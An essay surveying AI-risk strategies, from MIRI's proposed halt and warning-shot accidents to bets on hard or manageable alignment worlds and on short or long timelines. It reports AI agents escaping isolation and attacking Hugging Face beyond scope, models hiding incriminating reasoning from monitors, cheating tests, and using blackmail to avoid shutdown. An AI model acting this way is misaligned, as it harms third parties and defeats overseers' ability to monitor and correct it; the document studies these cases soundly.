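According to MIRI's 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares both think that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They think people should use a halt to find ways to become more intelligent, for example by copying a human mind into a computer, and that these more intelligent people should then solve alignment. Soares argues that working on human minds is much less risky than building AI from scratch, and that a regulator could tell much more easily whether the work had succeeded.

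This out needs nearly everything the halt needs. The technology also has to work, the halt has to last until it does, and the enhanced people have to be safe as well as better at alignment. A commenter on the update doubted that they would be safe, because even a kind person who ran for millions of subjective years with enormous power could destroy everyone by accident. The commenter expected this route to be safer than building a superintelligence with current methods, but not safe enough. Someone else suggested copying many minds and improving them slowly, so that none gained a decisive advantage.

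Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares attached a probability to the plan in the update. One commenter pointed to two sets of public forecasts. In the first, the leading explanation of how AI might turn out well was a worldwide halt followed by enhancement or mind copying. In the second, forecasters thought mind copying was very unlikely to arrive before human-level AI. The two are consistent if the forecasters thought every route improbable and this one slightly less so. Whether enhancement could come in time depends mostly on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Because the halt comes first, people who favour enhancement share MIRI's immediate political aim, though the commenter argued that researchers should start building the field now so that they can use a halt when it comes.

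### A frightening event that people survive

Several pessimists expect governments to act only after something terrible has happened. Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban, because a disaster could convince governments that the danger is real and give them something obvious to agree to forbid. They think the accident has to be large enough, clearly caused by AI, and not seem like something engineers could fix by adjusting the system.

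Larger accidents persuade more people but happen less often. With made-up numbers, an incident that kills nobody might have a 90% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then bringing a ban, which contributes 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a ban. One that kills thousands might have a 20% chance of happening and a 20% chance of bringing a ban, which contributes 4 points. For one that kills millions, the chances might be 4% and 60%, which contributes 2.4 points. On these figures, most of the chance of a ban comes from the medium-sized disaster. Any such estimate has to leave out disasters that come too late, when AI systems are already strong enough to prevent a ban.

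History gives some support to both sides. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors much harder to build, though neither effect has lasted anything like a thousand years. But governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year, or the devices that cause air pollution, which kills about 7 million.

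The physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, are preparing for this out. In Liron Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they dismiss a treaty under current politics because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect a rogue AI to cause deaths sooner or later, and give the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. After such an event, they expect Trump to negotiate directly with Xi. But nobody can say whether humanity will survive the first deadly event.

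A partial test came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Christiano considers the attack very similar to how a takeover attempt would unfold, though the agents did not aim to take over completely or treat people as obstacles.

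The Future of Life Institute called the incident the most urgent warning shot yet, but the response was modest. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the leading companies, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Trump's accord left the companies to regulate themselves.

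In late September, OpenAI reacted more strongly to further trouble by pausing training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned release of its next model. No government had forced these decisions, and OpenAI intended to resume training once it had better safeguards.

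This is roughly what the three features predict. AI had clearly caused the attack, but nobody had died, and the company could present the problem as one of containment that better safeguards would solve. The incident probably made the calls for pacing louder, but "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay had other causes too, so nobody can say how much of the change in opinion it produced. It also shows that incidents can accumulate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's anniversary, lists a series of them since the spring, some at OpenAI and some at Anthropic. Repeated small shocks might persuade people where a single one does not, or people might get used to them.

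If a ban on AI development depends on accidents, preventing them can make a catastrophe more likely, as Cappelen and colleagues argue with an imaginary case. In 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They conclude that some people should work on making sure that any accident or near miss leads to a ban, rather than on preventing accidents. They add that this is no argument against preventing a given accident, because one accident may do little to make a ban more likely and would certainly do harm. A near miss might also be enough to bring about a ban, even though the safety measure in their story worked.

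*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues against waiting for another warning. Waiting makes sense only for somebody who is sure that nothing can move governments sooner. For everybody else, the useful work is the same before and after a disaster, because a frightened government will need rules, inspectors and equipment that take years to prepare. MIRI made a similar case in 2024 for giving governments an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must. A government that builds an off switch gives up little if it never uses it, like the player who keeps a creature in hand for End Hostilities. The Harris brothers say the equipment isn't ready, so if Trump and Xi agreed to stop tomorrow, the United States could not be confident that China had done so.

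## Which worlds are winnable, and who disagrees?

MIRI campaigns for a halt because its leaders doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time. Many people who take the danger seriously disagree and work on technical research, safety standards or the security of AI companies instead. Most of them could accept the formula for comparing plans, which gives a plan credit only in worlds where it changes the chance of survival, but they disagree about which worlds those are.

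Suppose four of these people agree on a 30% chance that ordinary engineering will be enough to solve alignment, a 40% chance that it will take a large, well-aimed effort, and a 30% chance that no method known today will work. They could still make four different bets, because they may disagree about how much another year of work would improve survival in each world.

### Betting on the hard worlds

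Engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that humanity will probably survive if this works for alignment. The worlds where AI kills us are mostly ones where trial and error fails, so he thinks people who want to improve the odds should concentrate on those worlds.

Trial and error could fail because AI suddenly becomes much more capable, or because a system behaves well in order to deceive its testers. Wentworth spends more time on more ordinary failures. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers still have the problems. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT, has the same flaw. People reward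 answers that look good, so the training removes some real faults but also favours faults that people tend to miss, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power their house and gets one that works perfectly. They never ask whether the design could be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator gives them no reason to. Asking another AI for advice may not help. A medieval lord who saw an enemy making gunpowder could not judge between an adviser who warned of an explosion and one who said the ceremony let people see distant places. Feedback can also come too late, as it did with leaded petrol, whose harm appeared only after decades of widespread use.

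Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations hide problems all the time without killing everyone. He replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. This is reasonable, but it means hidden problems are fatal only if AI is powerful enough that one of them could be beyond repair, which many of his critics doubt.

His argument is more convincing about easy worlds than about hard ones. If survival in an easy world is already 95% likely, extra work there can add at most 5 percentage points. A world where survival is 5% likely has 95 points to gain, but there may be no work that gains any of them. One reader pointed out that technical fields usually advance by trial and error, so research that can't use it will probably achieve less. The same reader noted that some fields provide feedback faster than others, and that researchers can sometimes restate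 a problem so that they can test small cases. Another reader thought we may have only one chance to align a system that could overpower us, but that people often confuse this with being unable to learn much from weaker systems first.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) examines whether careful trial and error could lead from a fairly powerful AI that people more or less control, and that accepts correction in familiar situations, to one that accepts correction everywhere. Its author, whom Wentworth had challenged, still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction everywhere would be reckless and would probably fail.

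A LessWrong writer applied similar reasoning to people who were playing to their outs. These people acted as though alignment were easy because they thought we were doomed otherwise. The writer found this understandable but thought that, by the formula for comparing plans, the hard case still deserved the work. The writer also appealed to cooperation with our "counterfactual selves", the people we would have been if things had gone differently.

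One reader replied that they weren't playing to an out. They thought alignment really was easy, because models trained on human writing already have a good idea of what people value. Another answered that a superintelligence could understand what we want and still pursue something else. Someone who believes alignment is easy might do the same research as someone who assumes it only for planning. But the believer would need evidence about AI to change their mind, while the planner might drop the assumption after comparing it with other outs.

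### Betting on the manageable worlds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that "success without dignity" was possible. He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought the outcome was uncertain enough for every small improvement to matter, and he didn't want his estimate to reassure anyone.

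In Karnofsky's account, companies first have to build safe systems that are about as capable as people. They train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. He thought the text might give the model a humanlike idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, so that a little more training would be enough. Developers could also train AI watchdogs to find dangers in other systems, and test each system by trying hard to make it misbehave.

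Someone then has to prevent careless or malicious developers from releasing dangerous AI. Large numbers of safe AIs could help by finding a cheap alignment method that also works on much stronger systems, or by demonstrating danger in a way that persuades governments to enforce standards. They could also become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems.

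Karnofsky admitted that many readers would find this vague and wishful. He considered the three main arguments against it plausible but thought each was less than 50% likely to be right: AI might quickly outgrow its supervisors, human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions with it, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. But if each argument had a 40% chance of being right, they were independent, and any one of them was enough to cause a takeover, the chance of a takeover would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. His optimism therefore also depends on people being able to recover if one of these problems occurs.

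He contrasted his outlook with the view that we need a miracle and that only buying time and supporting brilliant researchers can help. If modest measures can help, public communication, good relations with regulators and information security matter too. A voluntary safety standard with loopholes might still make companies more careful, and security that delays thieves by a few months might give defenders enough time. He compared such measures to a bednet with large holes, which may still protect someone from malaria.

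Karnofsky suspected that some people prefer the miracle view because they would rather do research than deal with public relations. His own view could be convenient too, since he recommended considering helping a careful AI company succeed, and he disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He called this the riskiest of his four main proposals, because an AI company can do almost unlimited harm. The others were alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security.

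The philosopher William MacAskill, who put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1% to 40%, recommended an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. A blogger who agreed with him estimated the risk at 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five barriers to catastrophe would fail: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that current training methods fail to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no near miss frightens people into stopping, and 80% that the AI is able to defeat humanity.

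The two alignment barriers could easily fail for the same reason. If better methods always failed whenever current ones did, the result would be 8.6%, more than three times as high. The blogger said each figure already assumed the other barriers had failed. But it is hard to imagine that situation properly, and a 70% chance of success after the usual methods have failed seems generous.

The table covers the people discussed earlier who agree about difficulty. It uses invented figures to compare what a year's work might add in each world if Wentworth is right and if Karnofsky is right.

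| World | Probability | Points added there, Wentworth's view | Points added overall | Points added there, Karnofsky's view | Points added overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering is enough | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Alignment takes a large effort | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| No known method works | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Someone who accepts Wentworth's view should spend the year on the hardest world, where the work does three times as much good as in the next best world, while someone who accepts Karnofsky's should spend it on the middle one. They agree about how hard alignment is likely to be, so a better estimate of the difficulty might not settle their argument.

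### Spreading the effort

A planner who can't decide between these views could weight them equally. A first year's work would then add 1.2 points in the middle world and 0.675 in the hardest. If a second year in the same world achieves half as much, it would add only 0.6 points in the middle world, so the planner should spend that year on the hardest one. Falling returns are a good reason to spread effort across worlds, though not necessarily equally.

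Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a strategy of this kind. In its optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific work can prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control an AI more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios. In an optimistic scenario, its work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner. In a pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety methods could not prevent disaster and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could stop development. A nearly pessimistic scenario might call for a pause while research continued. The company also warned that the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists, and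 said it should therefore act as if it might be in a bad scenario until it had good evidence otherwise.

Collecting evidence is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the plan relies on a company to conclude that its own product is too dangerous to build. In 2023 Anthropic intended to promise not to develop models beyond certain thresholds unless they met safety standards. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had weakened such a promise and would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Competition is likely to be fiercest when the evidence is alarming, so this part of the portfolio now looks weaker.

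In 2025 Anthropic staff described a routine for finding out which scenario they are in. They would audit a model for misalignment in several ways, go back to an earlier stage of training if they found any, and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why alignment seemed intractable. Wentworth's essay describes how this could go wrong if each new attempt mainly removes the visible signs of misalignment, so that the audits eventually find nothing whether or not the problem is still there. The routine works only if the audits find faults that training has not taught the model to hide.

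*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* supports spreading effort for a different reason. It lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on and argues that the plan fails if any of them fails. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. A plan with several routes to safety needs only one to work, as with the four survival stories. Routes often depend on the same things, but a plan is still safer if it can survive a wrong assumption.

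Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, still takes the harder worlds seriously. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), adapted from an internal document, he says that most current models are fairly well aligned. But he thinks alignment could still be about as hard as the Apollo programme, because developers have mostly met easy versions of the problems. When he wrote, people could still read what a model had done and judge it. They won't always be able to do this with systems more capable than themselves.

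In early 2024 Hubinger had given the chances that three causes of misalignment would prove catastrophic.

- **Learning to predict text.** He gave this a 5–10% chance, and had lowered it to 1–5% by late 2025 because larger models had stayed predictors and had not become agents with their own aims.
- **Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character.** He had given this 10–15%. Developers had seen examples, but the models revealed their bad reasoning and were easy to catch.
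- **Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world.** He had given this 20–25% and still considered it the most worrying. A model that learns to run a business for years might learn to gather resources and power, and developers had done little training of this kind.

If the causes were independent, the chance of at least one proving catastrophic would have been about 32% to 43%. Lowering only the estimate for predicting text brings this down to 29% to 39%, so two years of good news about that cause make little difference to the total. Hubinger published no new figures for the other two causes.

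He also explained why bad characters might become harder to catch. When a model threatens to blackmail someone, he thinks it is probably copying AIs from fiction. A more capable model could copy its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned superintelligence would hide its aims better. He recommends studying the inner workings of models and deliberately creating misaligned ones, so that researchers know what their methods should find. Both could help people keep learning from mistakes when behaviour alone is no longer informative, so that trial and error works again in Wentworth's hard worlds.

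Readers disagreed about whether Hubinger had made alignment look too hard or too easy. One argued that existing efforts are working, because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders do, and that newcomers should therefore work on something else. Hubinger was confident that developers would succeed if they only had to remove faults they could easily detect. Another reader thought they might fail even at that unless companies and governments took extinction more seriously.

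### Letting political will decide

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities differently in 2025, by how much political will there is to address the risk of misalignment. Plan A needs a strong international agreement that gives people time to work on safety. Plan B needs a US government that prioritises protecting its companies' lead. Plan C needs a leading company that will use its lead to work on safety. Plan D is for a few worried people inside a company that does little about the risk.

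The same research can be valuable with ten years to finish it and useless with six months. Suppose the hardest world has a probability of 30% and the middle world 40%, whether or not governments slow AI down. A year spent on the hardest world would add 10 points there during a slowdown but only 0.5 if the race continued. A year of practical measures would add 5 points in the middle world during a race but only 2 during a slowdown, when other people would have time to do the same work. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, practical measures add 1.76 points overall and work on the hardest world adds 0.72. If the chance is 70%, practical measures add 1.16 and work on the hardest world adds 2.15. Work on the hardest world becomes the better choice when the chance of a slowdown rises above about 46%.

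Someone could therefore switch bets after an election or a summit without changing their view of alignment. They would also have to consider work that makes a slowdown more likely, because such work raises the value of other people's research.

In 2026 the AI Futures team, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its own detailed proposal, also called Plan A. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the team's record and mentions that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. That result is a good reason to listen to Greenblatt's predictions about near-term AI capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about how governments would behave in a crisis or whether alignment would succeed if they slowed AI development.

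Those who favour a controlled slowdown also disagree about what it would achieve. One participant in the debate observed that supporters tend to expect things to go fairly well if humanity makes a reasonable effort, while sceptics expect failure by default because they think people keep avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. The participant wanted to survey respected researchers about how the chance of solving alignment rises with each extra year of delay. Sorting worlds by how much political will they have depends on this relationship. If an extra year adds a lot, even a modest delay is worth pursuing, but if the chance stays near zero until decades have passed, only MIRI's long halt would help.

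### Who is being overconfident?

A reader of an online dialogue with Nate Soares complained that some people reason too much about outs and end up saying that perhaps we only need to beat China, that alignment may be far easier than we feared, or that we should bet on a warning alarming enough to make everybody act. Each of these could be an out, but none follows merely from people needing one.

The same reader asked Soares to try the exercise himself by describing what would have happened if the next six months went well, and how the safety community would have made a large difference if it did. The reader expected unusual answers and wanted to hear them whatever their probability. Asking pessimists for such answers seems a better remedy than avoiding the subject, because people with different views of the problem will notice different outs. The answers also make a pessimist's assumptions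 easier to criticise.

MIRI's defenders make a similar charge against people who expect a useful period between human-level AI and superintelligence. In an exchange about *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction, one critic complained that it treated superintelligence as arriving suddenly. The critic put the risk of an AI takeover at about 35%, and thought that three years with AI systems roughly as capable as humans would make a takeover about three times less likely, because people could study those systems and use them for research.

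A defender of the text replied that the critics were the overconfident ones, because they were too sure what those years would be like and felt safer by adding up many unlikely rescues, such as a breakthrough in understanding models from the inside, a last-minute pause, and slightly superhuman AI solving alignment for us. The defender expected these all to fail for similar reasons. Six rescues with a 10% chance each would give a 47% chance that at least one worked if they were independent, but only 10% if they always succeeded or failed together.

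Another critic thought there was about a 60% chance that AI systems would not begin scheming until after they had surpassed the best human experts. The critic gave perhaps a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would then manage to hand alignment research over to those systems. That made it the most likely single outcome in the critic's view, so planning for it would not be betting on a long shot. The defender found the story very hard to believe and saw this as wishful planning.

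They also disagreed about whether people can learn from weaker systems. One participant compared AI to a dragon that grows until it can burn a city. Even if you raise it slowly, or raise a hundred dragons, the participant argued, your method of handling them still has to work the first time a grown one could kill you. A critic agreed that some risk would remain but not that the method would probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even if nobody has tested it there.

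The critic thought it depended on when AI systems begin to plot and when they become able to win. If they plot long before they can win, people can catch them and try out remedies. If they can outperform people long before they plot, people can use them to solve the remaining problems. The danger is greatest when they begin to plot and become able to win at about the same time. The critic saw no strong reason to expect that, but admitted that the argument wasn't very robust. The argument is still a reason to look for misbehaviour by systems that people can still stop, which is alarming but also gives them something to study.

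### What 2026 has shown about the difficulty

Karnofsky's hopes depended partly on how companies would train their models. In 2023 he noted that the most capable models had received very little reinforcement learning, which he considered a good sign, and he guessed correctly that this would get worse. Jan Leike, Hubinger's colleague at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that reinforcement learning became much more important. Early models trained with a lot of it cheated on tests, deceived people and were often willing to use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough in 2025 to write an internal memo about it.

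He now thinks the memo has aged badly. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to provoke a model into misbehaving while another judges the results. By this measure, its models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. He found that fairly simple changes worked well. After Anthropic added training examples aimed at blackmail and similar problems, such behaviour fell almost to zero. His evidence makes it less likely that reinforcement learning leads quickly and unavoidably to misaligned models, but it comes from models whose work people can still read.

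One worry is that models behave well in tests because they notice they are being tested. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice this, and the model became less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concluded that such awareness explained only a small part of the improvement, though he couldn't say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

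His larger hope is that people won't have to align a superintelligence directly. They could instead build an AI that does alignment research as well as they do, and that they can trust to do it, and have it work on the harder problem. He thinks such an AI will be possible soon. When he wrote, Claude was already writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and doing most of the transcript reading. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without a clear measure of success and made little progress. But he thinks researchers can measure progress in many parts of alignment, and would gain a lot even if AI automated only the engineering.

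Hubinger supports using AI this way but thinks people still have to do the hard work of aligning the automated researcher first and understanding the problems well enough to judge its answers. If companies are racing, the automated researcher may also run out of time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that automated alignment research must ultimately produce a reliable estimate of the chance that the next system is not scheming, which involves many judgments that are difficult to check. Unlike a program that crashes, an overconfident safety estimate can look like a good one.

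A reader of Leike's essay commented that science corrects itself because researchers make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. If five independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error, all five miss it about 0.2% of the time. If their mistakes are identical, all five miss it 30% of the time. A reader of Karnofsky's proposals worried that even a well-aligned AI might speed up the development of stronger AI more than the thinking needed to keep that stronger AI safe. These concerns suggest that it is easier to produce more automated alignment research than to trust it, though they don't show that such research will fail.

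The evidence from newer systems is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Transformer, a publication about AI, read the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, as a warning. According to OpenAI, Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It is also unusually aware of being tested. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks.

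Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI, because a model can behave better in most situations and worse in a few extreme ones. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, since the figures count completed attacks. But an AI that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if its misconduct succeeds more often.

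Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests before the company shelved its release.

The July attack on Hugging Face took misalignment outside the test environment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the recorded reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". This gives some support to the critic in the dragon exchange, since investigators found the misconduct and could read the reasoning behind it. But they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis. Eight months earlier, Hubinger had written that models sometimes did too much for people to review comfortably, but nothing people couldn't understand.

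Good test results are weak evidence against the hardest world, because a badly aligned model that hides its aims would also do well. If good results had an 80% chance of appearing in the hardest world and a 95% chance in the others, they would lower the probability of the hardest world only from 30% to about 27%. Evidence that a model hides its reasoning could matter more. If such evidence were twice as likely in the hardest world as elsewhere, it would raise that probability from 30% to about 46%. These figures are guesses, and the hiding might have a simple cause that developers can fix.

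On Wentworth's argument, a model that behaves better but is harder to monitor is a bad sign, because people lose the chance to see what they still have to fix. Leike's evidence makes the manageable worlds more plausible, but his methods also depend on people being able to see what their models are doing. People who favour different bets therefore share a reason to keep models readable. Doing so would help Leike's trial and error continue for longer and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing that it was in one of its pessimistic scenarios.

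## Should one plan for AI that comes soon or late?

People who agree about how hard alignment is can still choose different work because they plan for AI arriving at different times. Some prepare for AI that arrives soon, when few people are ready and a year's work is a large share of all the work that will get done. Others prepare for AI that arrives late, because they think the worlds where it arrives soon are lost or because the projects they trust need decades. Both groups call their estimates of when AI will become powerful enough to transform or endanger the world "timelines".

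### When a year of work counts most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) called the drawback of starting early nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Someone could spend a decade on one way of making AI safe and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

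Other kinds of work are worth more the sooner people do them. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more effort. Skills last, so people who train early use them for longer. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, training and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. That advice relied on AI being far off, and he cited a survey of experts whose median estimate was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

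Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what to do when nobody knows the date. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years ("soon") with work for AI that arrives in the five decades after that ("later"). If a problem's difficulty is very uncertain, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. An extra year of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work anyone does before the deadline. An early deadline leaves less time, so *r* is smaller and the extra year counts for more. The value of soon work relative to later work is

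*p*(soon)/*p*(later) × *n*(soon)/*n*(later) × *r*(later)/*r*(soon)

where *p* is the probability of each timing and *n* measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Soon work was therefore about three times as valuable, although AI was much less likely to come soon.

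He also tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work tomorrow and the total grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two results.

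The estimates were extremely rough. In the first formula, the lowest ones make soon work 0.12 times as valuable as later work, and the highest make it 153 times as valuable. The probabilities have also changed since 2015, and several forecasters now think AI of this kind is more likely than not by 2035, the end of Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period. If the two timings were equally likely and the other medians still held, soon work would be 15 times as valuable as later work on the first assumption and 3 times on the second.

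A pessimist can reject this result by questioning the logarithm, which assumes such a wide range of possible difficulty that a little more work always has some chance of being just enough to solve the problem. Someone who is sure that alignment needs at least fifty years of work by exceptional people rejects that assumption, and expects an extra year of research before 2035 to achieve nothing, however few people are doing it.

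### Planning for an early arrival

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thought early 2025 was already late to be without a plan. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he considered it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company with no loss of ability. He found the published plans inadequate for such stakes and proposed his own, mainly to get other people's views. At a minimum, his plan required companies to protect their models and research secrets from theft, and to make sure that the first AI capable of alignment research isn't scheming against them.

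A commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* assumes governments will stay out and technical tools will have to be enough. Someone who expects AI just as early could instead plan for the US government to supervise the companies, restrain the race and improve security. So a planner who expects a short timeline still needs a view about political will to decide what to do. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a guide that draws on workshops with about 50 participants, takes a median date of 2027 as given, so it isn't evidence for that date.

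People who favour planning for AI that comes soon have reasons besides the small number of people working on it. They find it easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and they expect a close deadline to make them think more concretely. They also think an early arrival would be more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove, if anyone can remove it.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposed asking when people will be best able to influence the outcome, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. He used estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by March 2031. Greenblatt nevertheless puts only 15% of what he calls decision importance before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. On those figures, tlevin thought a master's degree beat going straight to work, because the more important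 years come later. He then added that one person's work counts for more if AI comes soon, since a longer wait would bring in many more people, including world leaders. This, he wrote, changes the sum dramatically.

MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, are less sure. They separate the probability of a timeline from its leverage, meaning the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline is correct. They accept that the usual arguments for focusing on short timelines are important, but think people overlook considerations on the other side, including how good the future would be for those who survive. Their note is rough, and they say they are not very confident in its methods or conclusions.

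### What decides between a soon project and a late one

An invented example can separate probability from leverage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI arrives soon and a 20% chance that it arrives late. A security project adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival if AI arrives soon, and a slow research project adds 1 point if it arrives late. Neither project helps if AI arrives in between or never. The first row of the table shows what each project is worth, and the other rows change one belief at a time.

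| What the planner believes | Soon project adds overall | Late project adds overall |
|---|---|---|
| The starting estimates | 0.05 points | 0.2 points |
| The soon project adds 0.5 points in its worlds | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| The late project has only a one in ten chance of working | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| AI is 70% likely to come soon and 10% late | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| AI is 80% likely to come soon and 5% late | 0.08 | 0.05 |

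With the starting probabilities, the soon project is the better choice if it achieves more than 40% as much in its worlds as the late project does in its own. With the starting effects, it is better only if early arrival is more than ten times as likely as late arrival. People can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about what a project will achieve, and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave estimates between 1.4 and 30 for a single ratio. A planner should therefore spend more time on the projects' effects than on the date AI will arrive.

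### Slow projects

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, arguing that governments and the wider world should do more to prepare for early AI, but that people already working on the problem may be betting too heavily on early AI. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time after considering them.

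Slow projects have to suit the world as it will be when they finish. Ord notes that by 2035 other companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and people who warned of an earlier transformation may have lost credibility. He therefore advises against plans that depend on details of today's politics.

Reprogenetics is a much harder case than a book, because the children have to be born and grow up before they can help. The LessWrong writer TsviBT defends it in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (August 2026). He thinks selecting or editing genes before birth is probably the best way to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, who might then solve alignment or find another way to avoid the catastrophe. MIRI's leaders also want more intelligent people to do that work, but TsviBT doubts that methods for adults would be quicker. Genetic researchers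 can learn from the billions of people already alive, whereas a researcher testing a treatment on an adult brain may wait a year for one result.

He agrees that reprogenetics is almost useless if AI arrives within fifteen years. His argument for working on it anyway has several steps.

1. Nobody should be very confident, say more than 80% sure, that AI will come within fifteen years. Current systems gained most of their abilities by copying human work, and they still learn far less efficiently than people do. Faster coding won't speed up the most important research much.
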